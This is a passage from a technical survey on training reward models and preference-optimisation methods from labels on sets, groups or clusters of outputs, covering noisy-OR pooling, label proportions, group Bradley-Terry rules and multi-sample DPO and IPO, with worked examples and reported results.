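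Noisy-OR also has a simple interpretation in terms of conditional probability. Learning that the set contains a flaw raises the probability that the first answer is flawed from 0.6 to $0.6/0.748 = 0.80$, and raises the other two probabilities to 0.40 and 0.13. The three add up to more than 1 because several answers may be flawed. The gradient of the loss with respect to each answer's raw score, before the logistic function turns it into a probability, is the current prediction minus this updated probability. Training therefore moves each prediction towards its updated probability.

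After training, the model can score a new output alone, and $1-p_i$ can serve as its reward. The three answers would get rewards of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Subtracting their mean gives advantages of about −0.27, 0.03 and 0.23, or about −1.30, 0.16 and 1.14 if the developer also divides by the standard deviation, as in the original version of GRPO. If the reviewer has judged the same set that the policy is training on, the updated probabilities are better because they include the verdict. They give rewards of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.87.

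### When flaws are not independent

Noisy-OR assumes that flaws are independent given the outputs, but answers to the same prompt often share flaws. Suppose four answers all cite the same source, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 that the source exists. Noisy-OR puts the probability that the set contains a flaw at $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$. The correct probability is 0.5, because the four answers are either all flawed or all sound.

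Taking the maximum gives 0.5 in this case. This rule is correct when flaws overlap as much as their probabilities allow. Real sets of answers usually fall between that degree of overlap and independence. A simple remedy is to treat answers that make the same doubtful claim as one member of the set and keep noisy-OR for the rest.

The fitting procedure also assumes that the verdict depends only on which outputs are truly flawed. If reviewers skim long answers and miss errors in them, this assumption fails and the model learns to rate long answers as safe. To correct this, the developer can plant known flaws and measure the share $\varepsilon$ of flawed sets that reviewers pass. The probability of a reported flaw is then $(1-\varepsilon)\hat P$. If the miss rate depends on length, $\varepsilon$ has to be a function of length.

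### Learning from shares

Sometimes the reviewer reports how many answers are flawed, not only whether any are. Training on such counts is called learning from label proportions. Kück and de Freitas illustrate it with election results, where an analyst knows that a party won 73% of the vote in one district and 25% in another and wants to predict how individuals vote.

The usual method fits the average prediction to the reported share, but this can miss information. Suppose the model predicts flaw probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for our three answers, and the reviewer reports that exactly one is flawed. The predictions already average one third, so the gradient is zero. Under these predictions, the probability of exactly one flaw is 0.514, and given exactly one flaw, the answers' flaw probabilities become 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. Training on the exact count therefore raises the first prediction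 and lowers the other two.

Shukla and colleagues compared the two methods on census data, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. When shares ranged from 0 to 1, the exact count scored 0.899 with sets of eight and fitting the average scored 0.888. With sets of 512, fitting the average did slightly better (0.883 against 0.879). On data from a gamma-ray telescope, the exact count did better with sets of eight (0.917 against 0.904) and with sets of 512 (0.909 against 0.881). The exact count is the better default for sets small enough for a person to read.

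However, it takes the reported number literally, and a reviewer who says "about a quarter" may be off by one or two outputs. Kück and de Freitas treat the report as a noisy measurement of the true share. A confidence parameter controls how closely the two must agree, and at zero the report has no effect. The developer can set the parameter separately for each group, for example lower for reports from hurried reviewers.

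### Turning set labels into a loss on single outputs

All the losses so far compare predictions with the set's label. Another family of methods estimates the loss the model would have if every output had its own label. Such an estimate is unbiased if it is correct on average.

Wei and colleagues build such a loss from the conditional probabilities above. In the three-answer example, the first answer counts as 80% flawed and 20% sound, the second as 40% flawed, and the third as 13% flawed. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss with individual labels if both independence assumptions above hold and the weights are correct. But the weights come from the model itself, so they may be badly wrong early in training.

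With cross-entropy and weights held fixed during each step, the weighted form has the same gradient as noisy-OR, so its main advantage is that it works with any loss. The measured differences are also mostly small. With shares reported for sets of six, Wei and colleagues reached 70.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 70.6% for the direct likelihood method.

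Peng and Zhang derive an unbiased loss that needs no estimates from the model:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,1)\big] + \pi_0\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean sets}}\big[\ell(x,0)-\ell(x,1)\big]$$

Here $\ell(x,1)$ is the loss on output $x$ if its label is "flawed", $\ell(x,0)$ is the loss if its label is "sound", and $\pi_0$ is the share of all outputs that are sound. The first term treats every output as flawed. The second term corrects this for the sound outputs by subtracting their "flawed" loss and adding their "sound" loss, using outputs from clean sets as the sample of sound outputs.

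This only works if sound outputs from clean sets are typical of all sound outputs. If each set comes from one prompt, they aren't, because clean sets then come mostly from easy prompts. Randomly assigning outputs from many prompts to each set fixes this, but makes each set harder to review.

The developer also has to know $\pi_0$. Peng and Zhang tested guesses from 0.5 to 0.9 when the true value was 0.757, and found that guessing too high usually did less harm than guessing too low. The loss must also have an upper limit, which cross-entropy lacks, so a flexible model can push the subtracted term towards infinity by memorising the outputs in clean sets. In Peng and Zhang's experiments, cross-entropy overfitted heavily and squared error overfitted much less.

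### How pooling goes wrong

Maximum can reinforce an early mistake. Suppose the second of our three answers is the flawed one, but the first has the highest flaw probability. Training raises only the first answer's probability, which makes that answer even more likely to be the maximum next time. Nothing corrects this unless similar answers also appear in clean sets. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that a sound output with a high score also causes errors at prediction time, because that one score is enough to make the whole set look positive. Noisy-OR reduces the first problem by spreading the update across all three answers, and more clean sets help with both.

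The mean has the opposite fault when the label is "contains a flaw". If one of twenty answers is flawed and the model predicts all twenty perfectly, the mean is 0.05 and the loss is 3.0. The loss reaches zero only if the model predicts that every answer is flawed. Under noisy-OR, the perfect predictions have zero loss. The mean should therefore be used only for labels that give a proportion.

Attention weights are unreliable as rewards for single outputs because they measure relative influence on one set's verdict, so they are not comparable between sets. They sum to 1 in every set, even one with no flawed answers. If one answer in four is flawed, it may get a weight near 1, but if all four are just as flawed, each may get 0.25. *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that researchers nevertheless often take attention weights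 as reliable estimates of the labels of single items.

*LadderMIL* (2025) states that a method can learn the labels of single items only if a predictor that sees one item alone could reproduce whatever the rest of the set contributes to that item's prediction. Attention doesn't guarantee this, because each item's weight depends on all the other members of the set.

One repair is conjunctive pooling, which computes a prediction $p_i$ for each output separately from its attention weight $a_i$ and pools the products $a_i p_i$. The developer uses $p_i$ as the reward and discards the weights. Outputs with weights near zero still get almost no training signal, so their predictions may be poor. Dropping attention may not reduce accuracy much. Shukla and colleagues trained with noisy-OR on 100 images of colon tissue, cut into small patches, and labelled 91.5% of images correctly, against 90.9% for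 the better of two attention methods. On sets of handwritten digits, performance fell more steeply with attention than with noisy-OR as the number of training sets dropped from 40 to 10.

### When few outputs are positive

In large sets, noisy-OR can give very small gradients if the model's initial flaw probabilities are too high. Suppose a set of 50 answers contains one flaw, and the untrained model gives every answer a flaw probability of 0.1. The pooled probability is already $1-0.9^{50} = 0.995$, close to the label of 1, so the loss gradient with respect to each answer's probability is only −0.006. If the model starts at 0.02 instead, the pooled probability is 0.64 and the gradient is −0.58, about a hundred times larger. The developer can lower the starting probability by setting the initial bias of the model's last layer.

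Set size also affects how informative a yes-or-no verdict is. A verdict is most informative when both outcomes are about equally likely. If 5% of answers are flawed, this happens with sets of 13 or 14, about half of which contain a flaw. With sets of 100, more than 99% contain a flaw, so there are almost no clean sets to show which answers are flawless.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of truth and falsehood inside 16 language models. They treated each statement as a set and its tokens as the members. Each set had very few positives because most tokens carry no signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, the words before "Latvia" are not yet true or false.

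Their method first fits a multiple-instance classifier to the labelled statements. It then ranks the tokens from all positive statements by score and relabels the top fraction as positive, if they come from the part of the statement that makes it true or false. It labels all other tokens negative. Finally, it trains an ordinary classifier on the new labels, ignoring which statement each token came from. A developer looking for invented citations could do the same, allowing only answers that contain a citation to be relabelled as positive. The fraction to relabel is a guess about how common positives are, and if it is too high, outputs without the flaw become training examples of it.

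### The weakest-link reward model

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* applies multiple-instance learning to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Having people label the steps is expensive, so the paper labels the whole solution by whether its final answer is correct, which a program can check cheaply. It assumes that a solution is correct if and only if every step is correct.

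Each set contains the successive beginnings of one solution: the first step, the first two steps, and so on. A beginning is positive if it contains an error, so the first one that the model marks as positive locates the first mistake.

These members depend heavily on one another because each contains all the earlier ones. With maximum pooling, training soon collapsed, and the predicted error probability stayed near zero for every beginning except the last, where it rose sharply. The last beginning is the complete solution, which is enough to predict whether the final answer is wrong, so the model can fit every set label without locating any errors.

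The paper's remedy is a weighted average in which higher predictions get higher weights:

$$\hat P = \sum_i w_i p_i,\qquad w_i = \frac{e^{p_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

A small temperature $\alpha$ brings this close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the mean. Every member keeps some weight, so none drops out of training entirely.

The weights themselves depend on the predictions, and this can bring back the problem of early guesses. For our three answers with $\alpha = 0.2$ and the label "contains a flaw", the full gradients are −2.09, 0.03 and 0.13. Training would raise the first answer's flaw probability and lower the other two, although a report of a flaw is no evidence that any answer is sound. If the developer treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient, the gradients become −1.48, −0.33 and −0.12. In the paper's test, this change raised the average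 F1 score from 62.5 to 64.3. (F1 here combines accuracy at finding the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy at recognising correct ones.)

In the main experiment, the researchers trained on about 445,000 maths solutions with labels based on the final answer. They compared their method with five other ways of training a process reward model without human step labels. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, their method had an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the best alternative. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. The method did less well on the hardest of the four test sets, where two of the alternatives had higher F1 scores than the larger model. It recognised 84.6% of correct solutions in that set but found the first error in only 11.3% of flawed ones.

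The method did much better with cleaner labels. The researchers took 30,000 solutions in which people had marked the first error, and kept only whether each solution contained an error. A different base model trained on these labels reached the 64.3 mentioned above, close to its score when trained on all the step labels. On questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics, the method scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for training on all the step labels.

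Solutions sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which breaks the assumption. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones and kept the "correct" labels. At 20%, F1 fell from 64.3 to 62.0, so moderate noise of this kind is tolerable, at least when it is spread at random. The researchers didn't use the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training would push a policy toward errors that the model misses.

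### Good accuracy on sets, poor accuracy on outputs

The collapse under maximum pooling is an extreme case of a common problem. A model can predict set labels well and still give poor rewards for single outputs. To predict that a set contains a flaw, it needs to detect only one flawed answer, and it may even predict the label correctly by flagging a sound answer when a different answer in the set is flawed.

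Peng and Zhang measured both kinds of error on photographs of house numbers, with sets of one to nine digits. They compared their method with Diverse Density, an older method based on noisy-OR, and with a model trained with a label for every digit.

| Method | Error on sets | Error on single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse Density | 13.6% | 12.8% |
| Peng and Zhang's method | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Trained on a label for every digit | 14.7% | 8.4% |

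The model with the fewest errors on single digits had the most errors on sets, so a developer who chose among these three models by set-level accuracy would reject the best one. Many published comparisons report only set-level accuracy. For example, Wei and colleagues tested their method for "at least one" labels on five standard datasets and reached 94.9% to 100% accuracy, but those datasets have no labels for single items, so the results can't show whether the method identifies the right items. A few hundred individually labelled outputs, kept out of training, are enough to reveal a large gap between set-level and single-output accuracy.

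### SafeMIL

Set labels can come from the collection a set was drawn from instead of from a judge. *SafeMIL* starts with 50 recordings of a simulated robot behaving unsafely and 200 unlabelled recordings that mix safe and unsafe behaviour, and draws one set at random from each collection. The unlabelled set probably contains some safe behaviour. If a share $s$ of the unlabelled recordings is safe, a set of $K$ contains at least one safe recording with probability $1-(1-s)^K$, which is 99.9% for $s = 0.05$ and $K = 128$.

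SafeMIL then trains a network to predict a cost for each moment of behaviour. A set's score is the average total cost of its members, and a Bradley-Terry loss pushes the unsafe set's score above the unlabelled set's. To save computation, the sets contain clips of five or ten moments instead of whole recordings. Some clips from unsafe recordings will look safe, but if the sets are large, the unsafe set should still have a higher average cost than the unlabelled one. Finally, the robot learns to imitate the unlabelled recordings, with more weight on those with a low predicted cost.

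The method uses the "at least one" assumption to justify scoring the unsafe set higher, but it pools with a mean. The mean is reasonable here because the training signal is a difference in average cost, not a yes-or-no label. The justification also assumes that all unsafe recordings have similar costs. Otherwise, a set with one safe recording and several very dangerous ones could have a higher average cost than a set of mildly unsafe ones.

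The experiments covered six tasks. The table shows how much the robot's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained on the true costs and rewards, so lower is better.

| Task | SafeMIL | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.19 | 6.91 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.16 | 60.43 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.86 | 25.68 |
| Navigation to goals | 5.61 | 10.33 |
| Navigation in a circle | 39.18 | 4.83 |
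| Navigation to buttons | −10.26 | −15.41 |

On the swimmer task, larger sets reduced the cost until it levelled off. On the goal-navigation task, set size made little difference, and sets of one or eight did about as well as sets of 128. The best alternative on the circle task learned from comparisons between single recordings instead of sets. A developer who already has labelled unsafe examples should therefore try individual comparisons before building sets.

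## Comparisons between two groups or clusters

When a judge marks group A as better than group B, that single verdict covers every member of both groups. How it should change each member's score depends on how the members' qualities combine, and reasonable rules give different scores even in small cases.

Suppose A contains outputs of strength 4 and 1, and B contains two outputs of strength 2. An output's strength is the exponential of its Bradley-Terry score, so an output of strength 4 beats one of strength 2 with probability $4/(4+2) = 0.67$. The table gives the probability that A wins under three rules, and the gradient of the log of that probability with respect to each member's score. The gradient is how strongly training raises or lowers that score after A wins.

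| Strength of the group | Chance that A wins | Push on A's members (4 and 1) | Push on B's members (2 and 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of strengths | 0.56 | +0.36, +0.09 | −0.22, −0.22 |
| Product of strengths | 0.50 | +0.50, +0.50 | −0.50, −0.50 |
| Best member's strength | 0.67 | +0.33, 0 | −0.17, −0.17 (a tie, split evenly) |

The product rule raises the score of A's weaker output as much as the stronger output's, the sum rule raises it a quarter as much, and the best-member rule does not raise it.

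Multiplying strengths is the same as adding scores, so the product rule suits a judge who weighs the total quality of each group. The sum rule suits a judge who picks the group containing their favourite of the four outputs. Under the Plackett-Luce model, each output is the favourite with a probability equal to its share of the total strength, so the favourite is in A with probability 5/9. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) uses this form for users who receive several responses and choose their favourite.

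Groups of different sizes cause another problem for the product rule. Under this rule, three outputs of strength 2 beat one output of strength 4 with probability $8/12 = 0.67$. Halving every strength leaves comparisons between single outputs unchanged but lowers this probability to 0.33. The favoured group therefore depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary when single outputs are compared. The sum rule gives 0.6 in both cases. A developer who prefers the product rule can keep the groups the same size or average the scores instead of adding them.

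### Ratings from team games

Statisticians have studied the same problem in games where players change teams. Huang, Lin and Weng introduced the sum rule in 2004 as the generalized Bradley-Terry model. Coyette, Modera and colleagues (2026), in *On rankings in multiplayer games*, propose the product rule and a fast way to fit it. Let $\lambda_k$ be the strength of player $k$, and let $P$ be the probability that the current strengths give to the actual result of a game. Each step of the fit is

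$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k\cdot\frac{\sum_{\text{games } k \text{ won}}(1-P)}{\sum_{\text{games } k \text{ lost}}(1-P)}$$

Unexpected results therefore count for more. Suppose a player won two games in which their team had a 0.5 and a 0.6 chance of winning, and lost one in which their team had a 0.6 chance. The player's strength is multiplied by $(0.5+0.4)/0.6 = 1.5$. The strength stops changing when the numerator and denominator are equal. If a player has never lost, the denominator is zero and the strength grows without limit.

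Coyette and colleagues tried the method on 300 games of whist played by the paper's 17 authors. They compared the product rule, the sum rule, the share of games won, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that counts each game as a win for every winner over every loser. No two methods ranked the players identically, but the ratings from any two correlated above 0.9.

The choice of rule thus mattered little when players averaged about 70 games each with changing partners. Players with fewer than 20 games tended to rank at the top or bottom. Sampled outputs usually appear in only one comparison, so their scores have to come from a shared reward model.

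TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006, handles rare appearances by tracking uncertainty. It represents each player's skill as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and it adds up the players' performances to get the team's. After a game without draws, each winner's mean rises by

$$\Delta\mu_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\,v(t)$$

Here $c^2$ is the total variance of all the players' performances, $t$ is the winning team's predicted lead divided by $c$, and $v$ is larger when the result is less expected. Each loser's mean falls by the same formula. Suppose two evenly matched teams each have a newcomer with variance 4 and a regular player with variance 1, and each player's performance adds noise of variance 1.5. Then $c = 4$ and $v(0) = 0.80$, so the winning newcomer gains 0.80 points and the winning regular gains 0.20. A reward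 model that estimates its own uncertainty could divide credit in the same way.

*The Player Kernel* (Maystre, Kristof and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar model for football, in which a team's strength is the sum of its players' skills. The data for the 2012 European championship covered 21,735 players, more than there were matches, so there was little hope of estimating every player's skill reliably. The model still predicted the tournament slightly better than betting odds, with an average logarithmic loss of 0.939 against 0.953, although the odds did better in 2016. As with set labels, accurate predictions for groups don't show that the members' scores are right.

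### Judging clusters to save time

A rating system can distinguish players more easily when their teammates change. A developer who mainly wants to spend less on labels instead groups similar outputs together, so that one judgment can apply to all of them.

In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) show a person a map of 2,000 moments from a simulated robot's behaviour. An algorithm places moments close together if they look alike or if the current reward model represents them similarly. The person hovers over points to see the images, draws loops around several clusters, and ranks the clusters. The software records a comparison for every pair of moments from different clusters, so ranking five clusters of 20 moments produces 4,000 comparisons. It trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on these comparisons, trains the robot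 with that model, and draws a new map.

Most of the labels came from a simulated person who ranked clusters by their true average reward. A real person labelled two of the three tasks, with similar or better results. The pairwise method compared two single moments at a time, with error-free answers that took three seconds each. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a point, the pairwise method needed 3,345 seconds of labelling to reach its best result, and cluster ranking matched it in 1,330. On a task where a robot stands on its head, the times were 12,489 and 1,800 seconds. On the third task, both methods soon came close to the best possible reward. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for each cluster's average reward, but people found this difficult.

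Kompatscher and colleagues built an interface that uses video clips, which can show movement that a single image cannot. It arranges the clips in a circular chart of nested clusters, so a person can choose a large cluster or a small one inside it. Before judging the two groups, the person can remove clips that don't fit or move them to the other group. For groups of $m$ and $n$ clips, the software records only $\max(m,n)$ pairs, which is enough for every clip to appear at least once.

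With two clusters of ten, this makes ten comparisons, whereas recording every pair makes 100. When Kompatscher and colleagues recorded every pair, the trained policies often got stuck in poor solutions. All 100 comparisons rest on one human judgment, so if that judgment is wrong, most of them are wrong too.

Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used the cluster interface and a pairwise interface for 21 minutes each to teach a one-legged robot to hop. They gave wrong preferences 10.8% of the time with clusters and 12.8% with pairs. The trained robots had an average reward of 1,043 with clusters and 648 with pairs, but the sample was too small for statistical significance. Participants rated the cluster interface as more useful but harder to use.

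Simulations on six tasks help explain the gain. When every method had the same number of preferences, clusters suggested by the software gave worse policies than single pairs, with an average normalised reward of 0.00 compared with 0.58. Clusters chosen by a simulated person did best, at 0.92, although their lead over single pairs was not statistically significant. The simulated person chose clusters using their true average rewards, which a real person can only estimate by watching. The main benefits of clusters therefore seem to be that they provide more preferences and let people choose informative comparisons.

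Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a larger simulation in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They scored each cluster by its members' average reward, then trained the reward model on one average point per cluster instead of passing labels down to the members. Across ten environments, cluster scores and cluster comparisons generally worked best of the six feedback types tested, and cluster scores held up better under noise than ratings or comparisons of single clips. But the simulated judge knew each cluster's average reward, which people in Zhang and colleagues' study found difficult to estimate.

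A developer can also create groups whose members share a known cause. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a robot whose behaviour depends on numerical weights for goals such as speed, exploration and safety. All the recordings in a group show the robot using the same weights. If a user prefers a careful group to a fast one, some combinations of weights can be ruled out as a match for that user's preferences, and further comparisons narrow the range. In tests with people, comparing groups was 17.8% more effective than comparing single recordings. The method never has to score a recording, because it only needs to estimate the user's weights, of which there are at most five.

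### Clusters that mix good and bad outputs

Suppose a cluster of ten answers contains seven good ones and three bad ones. Its purity, the share of answers that match the majority, is 70%. If a reviewer labels the cluster good and the developer gives every answer that label, the three bad answers get the wrong label.

Applying a preference between two clusters to every pair of their answers can rank some pairs wrongly and rank others in which neither answer is better. Suppose a cluster of seven good answers and three bad ones beats a cluster of three good answers and seven bad ones. Of the 100 possible pairs, 49 correctly put a good answer above a bad one, 9 put a bad answer above a good one, and 42 record a preference between two equally good or equally bad answers. If nine of the ten answers in the first cluster were good and nine of the ten in the second were bad, the counts would be 81,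 1 and 18.

If a reward model can detect quality but not which cluster an answer came from, it still scores good answers higher despite these errors, because correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by 49 to 9. The gap in scores is $\log(49/9) = 1.7$. But clustering algorithms group outputs by visible features, which the reward model can also detect. If the winning cluster consists of answers with bulleted lists, the model can fit all 100 comparisons by rewarding lists, and the cluster's three bad answers then get high rewards. Collecting more verdicts on clusters of the same kind doesn't correct this.

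Spot checks can catch low purity, but very small ones are unreliable. If three of ten answers are bad, a random check of three answers will include only good ones 29% of the time, and a check of five will do so 8% of the time. When a check turns up a bad answer, the reviewer can split the cluster and judge the parts separately. If one part has six good answers and the other has one good and three bad, giving each answer its part's label mislabels one answer instead of three, but requires one more verdict.

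After training, the developer can use the reward model to find answers that score far below the rest of their cluster, and send each one to a reviewer for relabelling. This works only if the model has learned something besides the cluster labels, so the developer should also relabel a few answers at random. If there is no time for relabelling, labelling every member 0.7 is more accurate than labelling every member 1, though it still doesn't identify the bad answers.

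### Multi-sample DPO and IPO

Cluster labelling assumes that each output has a quality of its own. Wang and colleagues use group comparisons to train models for diversity and other properties that no single output has. They extend DPO and its variant identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss.

Their derivation starts with a Bradley-Terry model in which the chance that group $G_w$ beats group $G_l$ is $\sigma(r(G_w)-r(G_l))$. Training should maximise the expected group reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. Among all possible distributions over groups, the best one is

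$$\pi^*(G\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(G\mid x)\, e^{r(G)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(G) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(G\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(G\mid x)\big)$ plus a constant, which cancels when two groups compete. Wang and colleagues then assume that the members of a group are independent draws, so the group's log-probability is the sum of its members' log-probabilities. They divide this sum by the group's size to keep size from affecting the result. Write $L(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of one output, and $\bar L_w$ and $\bar L_l$ for the averages over the winning and losing groups. The two losses are

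$$\mathcal L_{\text{mDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\bar L_w - \beta\bar L_l\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{mIPO}} = \Big(\bar L_w - \bar L_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The DPO version keeps rewarding a wider gap between the groups, while the IPO version aims for a fixed gap of $1/(2\tau)$.

Both losses contain only averages, so they push every member of the winning group up equally and every member of the losing group down equally. This is the product rule with averaged scores. Suppose the winning group contains each digit once and the losing group contains ten 7s. The single 7 in the winning group gets a tenth of the total upward push, while the 7s in the losing group get all of the downward push, so 7 becomes less likely and the other digits more likely.

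In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) independently derived the same kind of objective for image generators. They then used an inequality to replace it with a separate loss for each image. The sign of each loss depends only on whether the image's set won, so in effect every image receives its set's verdict.

### Results on random numbers, images and stories

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B on about 3,000 pairs of number sets, with evenly distributed sets as winners and uneven sets as losers. On 100 new prompts, the model trained with multi-sample IPO spread its probability more evenly than the one trained with ordinary IPO 95% of the time, and the multi-sample DPO model did so more evenly than the ordinary DPO model 80% of the time.

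However, ordinary DPO was also more even than the baseline on 99% of prompts, although it never compares two sets. Each of its training pairs has one number from a winning set and one from a losing set, and over many pairs, the numbers that are common in losing sets have their probabilities lowered more often. At the start of training, when all the log-ratios are zero, the average update over random pairs exactly equals the multi-sample update. Using whole groups mainly makes this update less noisy, at least early on.

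For images, Wang and colleagues used 50 occupations, training on 80% of them and testing on the rest. Each winning group had six images of people of different races and genders, and the losing images came from the original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the Simpson diversity index, whose maximum is 0.5 for the two gender categories and 0.67 for the three race categories.

| Training | Gender | Race |
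|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuning on the winning images only | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO on single pairs | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Multi-sample DPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Fine-tuning on the winners, with no comparisons, achieved about 85% of multi-sample DPO's improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from imitating balanced examples.

A small test in PopAlign shows what comparisons can add to imitation. The starting distribution has separate peaks for an over-represented group, an under-represented group, and unrelated outputs that don't appear in the training data. PopAlign and fine-tuning on the preferred samples both balanced the two groups, but only PopAlign kept the unrelated outputs. With the image generator SDXL, Li and colleagues had to write gender and race into the prompts to get balanced winning sets, because only 6 of 100 images of "doctor" showed women and none of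 100 images of "engineer" did.

In the fiction experiment, the winning stories came from Llama 3-8B with five different genres in the prompts, and the losing stories came from Llama 2-7B with no genre in the prompts. With groups of five, multi-sample IPO produced a more even spread of genres than ordinary IPO did (the KL divergence from an even spread was 0.050, against 0.125). Multi-sample DPO scored 0.142, against 0.170 for ordinary DPO. Quality scores also rose slightly, but the winning stories came from a newer model, so the experiment doesn't separate learning to vary genres from learning to write better.

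### Why the derivation fails for diversity

The derivation treats outputs as independent, which conflicts with the method's purpose. The reference model's probability for a group of independent draws is a product over its members. The best distribution multiplies this by $e^{r(G)/\beta}$, which is also such a product only if $r(G)$ is a sum over members. The derivation therefore holds only for additive rewards, which excludes diversity and balance.

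A small example has two outcomes, $a$ and $b$, and a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5. A pair of draws scores 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. With $\beta = 1$, the two draws differ with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$ under the best distribution over pairs. If a single policy gives $a$ probability $p$, two independent draws from it differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5.

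The loss also can't represent the preferences of a judge who values variety. Such a judge ranks the mixed pair $\{a,b\}$ above both $\{a,a\}$ and $\{b,b\}$, but the loss scores the mixed pair as the average of the other two scores, which can't be higher than both.

The effect of training on these verdicts depends on which losing pairs are in the data. Suppose $a$ has probability 0.9 under the reference model. If $\{a,b\}$ always beats $\{a,a\}$ and these are the only comparisons in the data, multi-sample DPO keeps lowering the probability of $a$ towards zero. If $\{a,b\}$ beats $\{a,a\}$ and $\{b,b\}$ equally often, the two kinds of verdict cancel and the best policy is the reference model, so the probability of $a$ stays at 0.9.

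In a more realistic data set, the losing pairs come from the reference model, so $\{a,a\}$ loses 81 times as often as $\{b,b\}$. The final policy then gives $a$ and $b$ equally often if $\beta = 4$, gives $b$ 90% of the time if $\beta = 2$, and gives $b$ almost always if $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO. Multi-sample IPO stops at a fixed gap, which prevents runaway changes. But if $\{a,a\}$ is the only losing pair, multi-sample IPO shifts the odds by the same factor whether the model began with 60% $a$ or 99%.

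Wang and colleagues got good results partly because they added the negative log-likelihood of the winning outputs to the loss. They did this because the model otherwise tended to produce numbers outside the requested range. This term is lowest when the policy matches the mix in the winning sets so, unlike the comparison term, it has the even spread as its target. Ordinary DPO and IPO had the same term in the number experiment, so it can't explain why the multi-sample versions did better, but it may explain much of the improvement that all four methods shared.

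### What group comparisons can still achieve

If the verdict is about average quality, the reward is additive and the objection no longer applies. Wang and colleagues' comparison of a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter model is an example. The larger model is better on average, but many of its individual responses are worse. If one of its responses beats one from the smaller model 70% of the time, and the differences in quality follow a normal distribution, the average of five of its responses beats the smaller model's average of five 88% of the time. With automatic labels that favoured the larger model, multi-sample training did better than training on single pairs. When GPT-4o labelled the pairs and groups instead, to remove the noise, multi-sample training had no clear advantage.

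In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) compared the averaged loss with three other group losses on verdicts of this type. They generated many responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and put the best eight in one group and the worst eight in another. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the four group losses had average benchmark scores of 50.9 to 52.0, compared with 48.5 for DPO on random single pairs. With a 32-billion-parameter model, they scored 57.5 to 59.6, compared with 56.5. With a 4-billion-parameter model, none of them beat the single-pair score of 32.8. The choice among the four losses made little difference.

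The likelihood term was important here too, because without it the winning responses became less likely during training and several runs collapsed. The comparison loss depends only on the gap between the groups, so it can decrease while the winners' probabilities fall, as long as the losers' fall faster.

Leng and colleagues also show how to convert any such loss into weights for single outputs. The program first computes the log-ratios of all the responses without storing the data needed for gradients. It then calculates the derivative of the group loss with respect to each log-ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on that response. This gives the same gradient as the full group loss and needs much less memory for large groups. The weights are per-output rewards with the sign reversed, and the program must recompute them at every step.

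*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the outputs in a group different weights in the group's reward, so a judgment about the group can affect some outputs more than others. But if each weight depends only on its own output, the weighted sum is still additive and can't represent a preference for variety.

When the goal is variety, the most direct fix is to draw new losing groups from the current policy throughout training. In the example with 90% $a$ and $\beta = 0.1$, training then settles at about 51% $a$ instead of near zero. As the policy approaches an even spread, $\{a,a\}$ and $\{b,b\}$ lose almost equally often, and their effects on the policy nearly cancel. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead encourages variety using pairs of single responses. From a pool of responses to one prompt, it picks a rare, high-quality response as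 the winner and a common, low-quality one as the loser, and it reports gains in both diversity and quality.

Another fix is to have the model write the whole group in one response and use ordinary DPO on complete lists, which drops the assumption of independence. But Cai and Zheng point out that the number of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, and that the model can't generate the items in parallel.

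They also prove that independent draws can achieve the best guaranteed win rate against competitors. Suppose a user sees $k$ responses from one policy and one from a competitor, and picks a favourite. The highest win rate that any policy can guarantee against every competitor is $k/(k+1)$, or 75% for three responses, and independent draws from a suitable policy achieve it. Standard preference training can fall short of this rate by collapsing the policy to the answer that most users prefer, which makes the extra draws redundant.

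## Rankings of the outputs within one set

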